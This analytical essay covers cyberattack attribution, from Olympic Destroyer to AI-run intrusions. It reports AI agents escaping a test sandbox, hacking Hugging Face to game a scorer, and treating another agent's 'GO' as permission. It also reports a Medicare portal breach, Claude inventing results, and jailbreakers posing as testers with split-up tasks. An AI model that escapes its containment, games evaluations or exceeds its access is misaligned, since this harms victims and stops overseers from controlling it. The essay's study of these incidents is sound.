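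By 25 February, American intelligence officials had anonymously told the Washington Post that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was responsible. They said it had used North Korean internet addresses "and other tactics" to shift the blame, according to SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). On 15 October 2020, two years and eight months after the ceremony, a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), prosecutors alleged that the hackers had deliberately imitated Lazarus as a false flag, and that two named officers had written parts of the malware. They said the motive was revenge for the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag.

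Four days later the British government also blamed Unit 74455, putting the probability that it was responsible at 95 per cent or more (UK government, *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*, 2020). It added that the hackers had posed as Chinese as well as North Korean. Moscow has repeatedly denied such allegations (Daily Sabah, 2020), and no court has tested the American charges.

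Olympic Destroyer looks more like a catalytic plot than Solar Sunrise does, because someone framed a nuclear-armed state for an attack on its neighbour. Shortly after the first accusations, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubted the revenge theory in *Russians Hacked the Olympics* (2018). If the Russians had tried to blame North Korea, he thought it more likely that they wanted to disrupt something between the two Koreas and the United States, though he admitted he did not know. But a false flag is useful to any saboteur who wants to avoid blame, whether or not he wants a war. The planted Chinese clues also fit a plan to confuse investigators better than a plan to start a war with North Korea.

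If the attack was a provocation, it was a weak one. The attackers had administrator access and could have devastated the Olympic networks, but they chose what Kaspersky called "light" destruction. The organisers' technicians limited even that by isolating the malware and replacing the affected machines. The damage did not require an urgent response from South Korea. The South Korean government also had good reason to doubt that North Korea was responsible, because Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the sabotaged ceremony.

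SBS reported that a month after the attack, the authorities had still not publicly identified a suspect. Kaspersky found the Lazarus match on 13 February, four days after the ceremony, but held it back because it "seemed too good to be true". If the company had published it that day, North Korea would have been the best-supported suspect for several weeks. Relations between the two Koreas were thawing in February 2018, so the case is weak evidence of how Seoul would have read the same clue during a military confrontation.

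### Cheap and costly evidence

A clue is worth more the harder it is for an innocent suspect's enemies to produce. Probability theory expresses this as

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{clue})}{P(\text{innocent} \mid \text{clue})} = \frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})} \times \frac{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{innocent})}.$$

The left side is the odds that the suspect is guilty once investigators have found the clue. They get it by multiplying their starting odds by the last fraction, which is how likely the clue is if the suspect did it divided by how likely it is if someone else did.

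Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators begin with even odds that North Korea is responsible, and that a Rich header matches by accident once in a million cases. The match would be close to proof if nobody forged headers. But if one in five other attackers would plant this one, the match is at most five times as likely if North Korea is guilty as if it is not, and the probability of guilt cannot rise above 83 per cent. The match is therefore strong evidence only if forgery is rare as well as accidental matches. More clues of the same kind don't help much, because an attacker who has copied the header can also copy a file name and a deletion routine.

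| Evidence | What a forger needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | A rented server, or any computer with weak security | Emirnet in 1998, North Korean addresses in 2018 |
| Language, names and clock times | A translator, or a changed setting | Fake emails in Korean and French |
| Reused code | A copy of the other group's software | The wiper's deletion routine |
| Rich header | The same copy, and knowledge of an obscure record | The Lazarus fingerprint |
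| Long-run infrastructure | Control of the suspect's servers and accounts over months | Resources shared by several GRU operations |
| Human sources | People who will lie consistently, or whom the forger has fooled | The California teenagers' confessions |
| Intercepted communications | Knowledge of which channels are tapped, and a long performance on them | The recorded chats of February 1998 |

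The first four kinds are easy to fake. A few payments are enough to disguise routing. Kaspersky followed the Olympic attackers to a server in Argentina, which someone using a Norwegian address had bought from a Bulgarian reseller. The Norwegian address belonged to a commercial service that hides its customers' locations, and a related trail ended in Kazakhstan. Even a perfect trace identifies only the machine, which is the lowest level of attribution. Clock times can be wrong even when nobody has forged them. The clock on one computer in the Solar Sunrise case was more than two years slow, and investigators had to correct its chat logs before they could use them. Working hours are hardly more reliable, and they may mean nothing when the intruder is an AI agent.

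Similar code also often has an innocent explanation. Two components of Olympic Destroyer resembled other malware only because both used Mimikatz, a free tool for stealing passwords. The forgers copied the Rich header without making the rest of the program match it. A more patient forger could have avoided this mistake by using the old tools throughout.

The last three kinds of evidence are hard to forge because the forger has to keep up the deception for a long time or in places he can't see. Prosecutors alleged that on 6 and 8 February 2018 a GRU officer created fake email accounts in the name of a timekeeping company's chief executive, using some of the same infrastructure as the attack on the ceremony. They also alleged that Unit 74455 reused servers and accounts against many different victims. To frame the unit this way, a forger would have had to control its equipment and imitate its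 work for months before anybody was looking. One intelligence service might be able to do that to another, so such evidence is not conclusive, but a criminal gang almost certainly couldn't.

The evidence that is easiest to forge tends to arrive first, so a government that must decide within days will mostly be judging that kind. In Solar Sunrise, investigators found the Emirnet connection while they were still trying to trace the intruders, and the confessions took three weeks. Kaspersky had the Lazarus match for Olympic Destroyer within four days, but the indictment took years. Sometimes the better evidence never comes. Moonlight Maze was a much more skilful series of intrusions into American research computers in the late 1990s. Hamre told Frontline that investigators traced it in "a certain direction", but that when he left office they still did not know whether that was the real source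 or a front.

### Why governments know more than they publish

Evidence that is hard to obtain is also the hardest to show to others. In their indictment, prosecutors named the officer who wrote particular emails and alleged that, shortly after the attack, the hackers logged in to a server in Moscow at 2:23 p.m. to look for news about one of the timekeeping companies. They did not explain how they knew. Some of the detail could have come from company records. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), it thanked Google, Facebook and Twitter, along with British intelligence. But the hackers ran the Moscow server themselves, so knowledge of the login suggests some other kind of access, and explaining it would help the GRU shut it off.

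The FBI had the same problem on a smaller scale in 1998. It classified the Solar Sunrise investigation as secret early on, because monitoring was useful only while the intruders kept talking. But American law required the Air Force to display a notice on a system it was monitoring. One intruder saw the notice and mentioned it to another online, and they carried on, although professional spies would probably have left.

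Secrecy makes a false accusation harder to correct. In February 2018 officials in Washington apparently already believed that the North Korean clues were fake, but the public had only anonymous quotations. Schneier pointed out that nobody outside could verify them. This did little harm because the officials were clearing North Korea. If they had secretly and wrongly concluded that North Korea was guilty, its government could not have examined the evidence, and outside experts could not have found the mistake the way Kaspersky found the forged header.

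## The AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, accused a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, of espionage. The hackers had used Claude for most of the work, so Anthropic held their accounts and conversations, but it published almost nothing from them. Outsiders could expose the forged header in Olympic Destroyer because they had the file, but they did not have the evidence behind Anthropic's accusation.

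### What the hackers did and what Claude did

The fullest account of the campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations in several countries and got into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

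The hackers had built a program around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write software and run commands by itself. A person entered a target, and the program divided the attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The hackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, broke in, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service. It mostly used free tools that any security tester could download.

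Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, and they had to approve each break-in, the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and telling it to go ahead. Anthropic based its estimate on the volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations a second.

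That percentage measures the amount of work, not its importance. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that humans did the hardest part, which was building the program. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without AI. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

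A person picked every victim of GTG-1002, so it was a human operation that used an AI tool. The dispute is over who that person worked for.

### How Anthropic came to name China

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored. It did not express this as a percentage, unlike the British government, which had given a figure of 95 per cent for Olympic Destroyer. According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), the company did not disclose how it had discovered the attack or identified the hackers, or who the 30 targets were.

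Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic attributed the campaign to China partly because the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. He said its targets also matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not reveal.

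The working hours are weak evidence, because anyone can deliberately keep a particular schedule. The targets don't narrow down the suspects much either, since many intelligence services and criminals would like to get into large technology companies. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence if GTG-1002 used servers that only a known Chinese group controlled, but it means little if both groups rented from the same commercial service. Klein did not say which was the case.

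There is also some doubt about what "state-sponsored" means here. An article in Just Security described China's state-affiliated hacking groups as businesses that break into many organisations and sell what they find to government and commercial customers, and argued that GTG-1002 fits this pattern. Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the FBI traced break-ins at the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA to a private Chinese company that sold stolen information to China's intelligence services. A government that buys stolen documents shares the blame for the theft, but it may not have chosen the victim or known about the break-in beforehand. In a crisis the victim would need to know whether an official ordered the intrusion, because one that no official ordered reveals little about the government's plans.

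### The denial and the criticism

China denied the accusation the next day. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said he was not familiar with the details, called the accusation groundless and said that China fights hacking (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed it as "unfounded speculation" (Fox Business, *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*). China would have denied the accusation whether or not it was guilty, so the denials are not evidence either way.

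But Lin also complained about the lack of evidence, and so did security researchers with no reason to defend Beijing. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders can look for on their own systems. A consultant quoted by The Stack found not even an "attribution hint". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to know how often Claude had failed and how often people had stepped in.

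Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, argued that the disclosure was good advertising because the hackers had preferred Claude to Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Anthropic also had a political interest. When Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress about the campaign, he also argued for keeping advanced chips out of China. But Anthropic was admitting that hackers had talked its model into attacking governments, which a company is unlikely to invent. Its interests justify asking for the evidence, but they are not a good reason to assume that the attribution is false.

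Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned the choice of Claude. She told CyberScoop that if she were a Chinese state hacker, she would have built something in-house, because an American company with a large security team was likely to catch her. She concluded that the hackers wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington. Someone who wanted China to take the blame would also have a reason to be seen, though nobody has produced evidence of a false flag. A more ordinary explanation is that Claude was the best tool available and the hackers expected to finish before anyone noticed. Graham testified that Anthropic caught them within two weeks of their first confirmed attack.

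Anthropic told its critics that it had shared the indicators privately. Klein said that technology firms, research labs and others with information-sharing agreements had received them, but that the company did not want to release them publicly. This partly answers Beaumont's complaint, since some defenders could search their networks. It does less to support the attribution, because indicators help people recognise the same intruder elsewhere but don't show who the intruder works for.

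American politicians accepted the attribution quickly. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated it, citing Anthropic, in a letter asking the company to testify. In the hearing transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), a subcommittee chairman refers to a "PRC-affiliated cyber incident", and Graham says under oath that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group. Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) had to ask the National Cyber Director when Anthropic had told the government and which agencies were investigating. Fox Business noted that independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution, and no American agency seems to have confirmed it publicly since.

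Blaming a government is the first step by which an incident could lead to war, and in this case a private company did it. Legislators accepted Anthropic's attribution without any public sign that an intelligence agency had checked it. Anthropic may well be right, but a mistaken attribution would have spread just as fast by the same process.

### How AI agents weaken the evidence

An attack reveals fewer of a person's habits when AI does more of the work. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives the example of Russian and Chinese hackers who ask the same AI model to write an attack script, which then does little to tell them apart. Lohn adds that an attacker could direct the model to imitate another group's methods. An agent could also do the painstaking work that the forgers of Olympic Destroyer skipped, so a careful false flag would take much less human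 effort.

AI also lets attackers change their code faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents watched for signs that security products had detected its malware. When that happened, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Constant rewriting would also reduce the similarities that analysts use to link attacks.

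An attack's sophistication also used to help identify who was behind it. An attack on dozens of organisations at once suggested a state, because few others could afford the staff. In 2025 Anthropic said that GTG-1002 had reached a scale usually associated with states. By September 2026 the company had concluded that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation. One French-speaking activist had attacked 42 organisations and got into at least 14. Another group, GTG-10007, had targeted about fifty, including government agencies, using teams of AI agents that searched for undiscovered software flaws around the clock. Its operators were Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates.

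GTG-10007 is a good warning against reading a state into the evidence. It collected American military documents and scouted foreign government networks, which looks like the work of an intelligence service. Yet its operators reserved their hands-on break-ins for victims inside China, and Anthropic did not say that a government was behind it. One student was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. (In the same publication Anthropic called the 2025 campaign "suspected" state-sponsored. That may only be house style, but it is more cautious than what Graham told Congress.)

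Weaker attribution makes hidden attacks more tempting, even if victims never blame the wrong country. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that deterrence works only on an attacker who expects that he might get caught. Hidden attacks would probably become more common, which would give governments more chances to make a mistake.

### What a provider's records can add

Even if an AI agent does everything, some evidence survives, and Lohn lists the attacker's motives, the location and ownership of the computers used, and the communications of leaders and commanders. AI can also help investigators search far more data than they could read themselves. He thinks this might shorten attribution from months or years to a period short enough for governments to still use the result. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to analyse the GTG-1002 data. The company publicly named a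 state within two months of noticing the campaign, far sooner than American prosecutors did for Olympic Destroyer.

The bigger change is that a company may have a record of the attack as it happened. When hackers use a model that runs on its developer's servers, every instruction passes through those servers, so the developer can keep the instructions, the agent's commands, the results and the account details. Lohn mentions such logs as material for forensic investigation. Sonic's records in the Solar Sunrise case only showed who had connected and when, but an AI provider's log can contain the orders. It might show whether the attacker wanted to copy a database or destroy it, or that no human had ordered the intrusion.

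Lohn suggests that defenders could capture an intruding agent and question it, or run it in an isolated system to see what it does. Finding that it only looks for documents would be somewhat reassuring, but he warns that the attacker could probably replace it with a more aggressive version at any time.

Still, a log shows which account was used, but not necessarily who used it, and hackers steal accounts. Programs connect to a model with an API key, a kind of password that also determines who pays. In 2026 Anthropic found that the French-speaking activist had run a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and that his requests were mixed in with the real owners'. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic listed "cover" among the benefits to the thief, because the activity appears to come from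 the key's owner. So far the thieves seem to have taken whatever keys they could find. Someone trying to start a conflict between two countries could instead steal a key from a company close to the government they wanted to frame.

The contents of a log can mislead too. GTG-1002's operators lied to Claude about who they were, and someone framing China could as easily write instructions in Chinese and mention a Chinese ministry. The log also includes results that Claude exaggerated, so investigators have to compare it with the victims' systems to learn what happened. Anthropic could see only what the hackers did through Claude, not what they did with other tools or discussed among themselves.

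Only Anthropic can search its logs, and Beijing has little reason to trust what an American company that sells to the American government reports finding in them. Distrust would be a worse problem if the model belonged to a company in the accused country. That company might hold the only record that could clear its government, and the victim would suspect the company of editing it.

### Models that leave no provider log

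Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no developer sees the instructions or can ban the account. Lohn expects attacks to be harder to observe or interrupt if capable models spread this way. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* describes open models as not far behind commercial ones. The choice of model is little evidence of an attacker's nationality, since an attacker in any country can download a Chinese model, and GTG-1002 used an American one.

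Investigators would then have to rely on older kinds of evidence, such as the victim's network records and intercepted communications. If the attacker rented computers to run the model, the rental company might know who paid, but it would not normally have a record of the conversation. AI agents do leave one new kind of trace, because they need written notes to continue a long job. Claude kept detailed files for GTG-1002 on the systems it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack. GTG-10007 saved its target lists and standing instructions in the same way. Police or an intelligence service that got into the attacker's computers could read such files even if no provider had a copy.

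An attacker who needs to stay hidden can use an open model instead of a hosted one, while an attacker who wants to plant a false story may choose a hosted model so that the provider finds the story. Provider logs are therefore likely to be most useful against criminals, careless spies and malfunctioning agents, and least useful against the kind of skilled provocateur Kahn and Johnson had in mind.

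### Later accusations and the absence of retaliation

Anthropic's case against GTG-20006 in September 2026 was easier for outsiders to assess. The company said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. This time Anthropic included a section of indicators. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July, attacking hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi, so readers could compare the two companies' findings.

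The American government's main public accusation against China over AI in 2026 was about copying AI models, not break-ins. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from Claude and other American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP (2026). This is a much weaker charge than saying the government ordered it. China rejected the accusation. In the same dispute, its commerce ministry had threatened "all necessary measures" after Washington raised the prospect of sanctions, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*. Those threats were about trade, and neither side spoke of force.

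No government appears to have retaliated for GTG-1002. The hackers stole information but broke nothing, and governments usually answer spying with protests, arrests or spying of their own. Graham described the targets as foreign governments and global companies, which gave the US government less reason to treat the campaign as an attack on the United States. There probably would have been no retaliation even if Anthropic had named the wrong country.

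A crisis would make that less certain, because access gained for spying can also be used for sabotage. Lohn considers the two hard to tell apart and thinks one can easily be turned into the other. In at least one break-in, Claude created a hidden account for later use, and Anthropic found signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams. If a victim had discovered this during a confrontation over Taiwan, it would have had to judge whether the intruders meant to read its files or shut down its systems. The best evidence of their intent would have been the instructions in Anthropic's logs.

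## OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face and an Australian government system

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and of the Australian government. Unlike in the attacks by hackers who used Claude, no human chose the targets or ordered the break-ins. Hugging Face discovered its breach a week before OpenAI knew about it, whereas OpenAI knew about the Australian breach for at least four weeks before it told the Australian government. Neither victim was a rival of the United States, so neither breach came close to starting a conflict. But both were real misaligned actions, and the records are good enough to measure how long it took to establish that no human had ordered them.

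### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, AI agents try to find and exploit flaws in software, and some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on an isolated network to contain them. The agents escaped the network and reached the internet. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

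| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The first of the agents' actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent of unknown origin broke in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents on its own network |
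| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI recognises its models |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes its forensic report |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and two outside research groups publish theirs |

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary of the forensic report, which covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents were using, and matched them against its own records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets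 that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

Hugging Face concluded from this that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation on 21 July. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, disagreed after OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents already had a way to produce an answer to any task. They said the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had not earned.

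By then OpenAI had revised its account. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wrote that most agents already had the right answer but expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents had no need to break into another company.

Whether the agents were stealing answers or studying the scorer hardly mattered to Hugging Face, but in a dispute between governments, the intruder's purpose may be the main question. Hugging Face had unusually rich evidence and came close to identifying the motive, but investigators needed the agents' reasoning to determine it fully.

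Even the reasoning could mislead an investigator who saw only part of it. About 700 agents took part in the attack and coordinated through an improvised message board. One of them noted that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as permission, writing, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" Anyone who found only these messages might reasonably think that a human commander had approved the operation. (Other agents refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".)

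### What Hugging Face could tell before OpenAI spoke

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it was already confident that an autonomous system had carried out the whole intrusion. The attack had involved thousands of small actions from many short-lived machines, and the software running the agents looked like a security research tool. Hugging Face also knew which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and had found no sign of tampering with its public models.

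Hugging Face did not know who was behind the agents or which model they used. Its disclosure offered two possibilities, a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without safeguards. Both assumed an outsider who wanted to break in. The disclosure did not include the true explanation, that a developer had removed the safeguards for a test and lost control of it. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police. According to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), it had called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI about the cause.

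After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that his company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Like Hamre's recollection of Solar Sunrise, his statement came after the culprit was known, and the disclosure of 16 July doesn't mention the suspicion. His account may still be true, since a company has good reason not to accuse a customer on a hunch.

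Hardly anyone seems to have blamed a country in the five days before OpenAI came forward. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* described the attacker in that period as unknown. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day before the admission, treated the story as a milestone in automated hacking. The lack of accusations was probably due in large part to the target, which was a website for sharing AI models rather than a military network. There was also no crisis to make a particular government the obvious suspect.

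If a Chinese company's model had done the same thing, Schneier wrote in August, "This would be an international crisis." He gave no argument, but he might be right about the level of alarm. Within a day of OpenAI's confession, Delangue said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. He could work with OpenAI's staff directly, and both companies were subject to the same police and courts. An American victim would have had much less reason to trust a Chinese company's account.

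The only Chinese system known to have played a part in the incident helped the defenders. Hugging Face first asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) argues that banning Chinese models could leave American companies less able to defend themselves. Investigators who have to attribute an attack quickly also need a model whose safeguards won't stop it from analysing the evidence.

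### How OpenAI recognised its own models

OpenAI did not recognise the attack from Hugging Face's description. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was worried that it might be a victim itself. Two days later a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network, where agents were now breaking into the company's own systems. Investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files the agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. OpenAI learned from this reply that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The software developer Simon Willison called this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

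Two further matches confirmed it. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an account at another company that the agents used for storage. The server name was weak evidence by itself, like the routing clues in the Olympic case, and it is unclear whether Hugging Face had realised whose server it was. The stolen keys were much better evidence because Hugging Face had not published a list of them, so a stranger would have had trouble producing the same ones.

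OpenAI had records of the agents, like the provider logs that Anthropic held on GTG-1002, but did not know which records to look for. Hugging Face knew the attack in detail but had not identified the culprit. To solve the case, each company had to tell the other something it would normally keep secret.

They were also lucky that the agents kept going. OpenAI says the activity that triggered the alert of 19 July played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to start looking.

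OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. When a related security incident began on 5 July, the people in charge of the response did not realise the significance of the message board. OpenAI had automated monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

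Some people at OpenAI knew something was wrong nearly two months before the company knew it had attacked anyone. If a government had asked OpenAI on 14 July whether it was responsible, the company might have denied it in good faith.

OpenAI was also slow to disclose an attack on a wiki, which it confirmed only after Reuters had published the story (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the attack for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but did not say when it had learned of the attack.

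### The Medicare breach

Three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government computer system. The fullest chronology is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public models.

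The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and retrieved public and unpublished data. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or passwords, deleted anything, or set up a way to return. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the information was aggregated medical statistics and called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

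The government found out twelve weeks later. The delay had three parts.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from the second day, technical staff at one Australian agency |

At first, OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done. It found the breach by reviewing what it described as billions of test and training runs, and had written it up internally by 12 August. Australia's security agencies had not noticed either. On 24 July, five weeks after the breach, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published advice on the lessons of the Hugging Face case without knowing that an OpenAI agent had already been inside an Australian government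 system.

The second period is harder to excuse. OpenAI may have wanted to check its findings first, but that alone is a poor explanation for a month's silence. It had told Hugging Face on the day it recognised its models. Hugging Face was already investigating and had gone public, while nobody in Canberra was asking questions. OpenAI therefore had less reason to hurry in telling the Australian government, but that does not make the delay easier to justify.

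At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Canberra time, OpenAI finally emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It used an address where members of the public can report security flaws, and described the intrusion as a "security vulnerability". OpenAI was reporting its own intrusion in the way a researcher would normally report a bug. It should have contacted someone more senior than the staff who check a public inbox.

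Those staff saw the email about 36 hours later. They checked the flaw the following Monday and confirmed on Tuesday that it was real. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) that the government still was not confident it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

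The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was in New York for the UN General Assembly, and so was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Albanese phoned him to express "extreme concern" and then made the breach public. He complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government and that the way it did so was also unacceptable. He announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian agencies had missed the intrusion. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also raised the breach in a UN speech and that three other government systems might be affected. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

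Albanese and Marles were angry with OpenAI and never accused the US government. They could hardly have blamed it by mistake, because they learned of the breach and its cause from the same email. Marles accepted that nobody had intended the intrusion or asked the agent to carry it out. Australia is also a close ally of the United States, and the breach was almost three months old when the ministers learned of it.

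A late admission is most dangerous when the victim has already detected the intrusion. The victim in the Medicare case never did, so the twelve-week delay caused no diplomatic harm. Hugging Face, however, knew for about a week that it had been attacked before it learned who was responsible.

Other developers have had similar accidents. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on websites run by US government agencies, though it called the impact minimal.

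### A counterfactual: the same breach at a Chinese ministry

In an imaginary case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the statistics portal of a Chinese ministry and does exactly what the real agent did in Australia, down to the small test file. But China and the United States are in a crisis over Taiwan, with warships moving and each government watching for signs that the other is about to attack. The Australians never detected the real breach, but in this case Chinese security staff, on alert because of the crisis, find the intrusion after three days.

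The investigators might well trace the agent to OpenAI, since the name of an OpenAI server turned up in the Hugging Face evidence. Even after correctly identifying the machine and the company, they could still wrongly conclude that Washington had ordered the intrusion, and nothing on the ministry's server could show them that it hadn't.

The details would look hostile. Writing a test file shows whether an intruder can change things on a computer, which a saboteur would want to know. An analyst who expected a war could mistake the agent's interest in medical spending for research into how China would treat its wounded. If the agent had also tried other departments, as the real one did, the attempts would look like a campaign. These readings would all be wrong, but each would be reasonable for someone who already suspected the United States. False blame therefore seems quite likely, perhaps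 more likely than not.

Beijing would presumably demand an explanation, and Washington would ask OpenAI. If OpenAI took as long as it did in the Medicare case, it would not find a record of the breach for another seven weeks. Washington might therefore first answer that neither the government nor the company was involved. If OpenAI later found the logs, Washington would have to say that a company's test had caused the breach, and this honest correction would look just like a second lie.

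Beijing would also have reason to doubt that explanation because a guilty government would say the same thing, and the only logs that could support it would belong to an American company. The explanation is also strange, since Washington would be asking Chinese officials to believe, during a military confrontation, that a computer program had broken into their ministry because someone wanted to know about drug spending.

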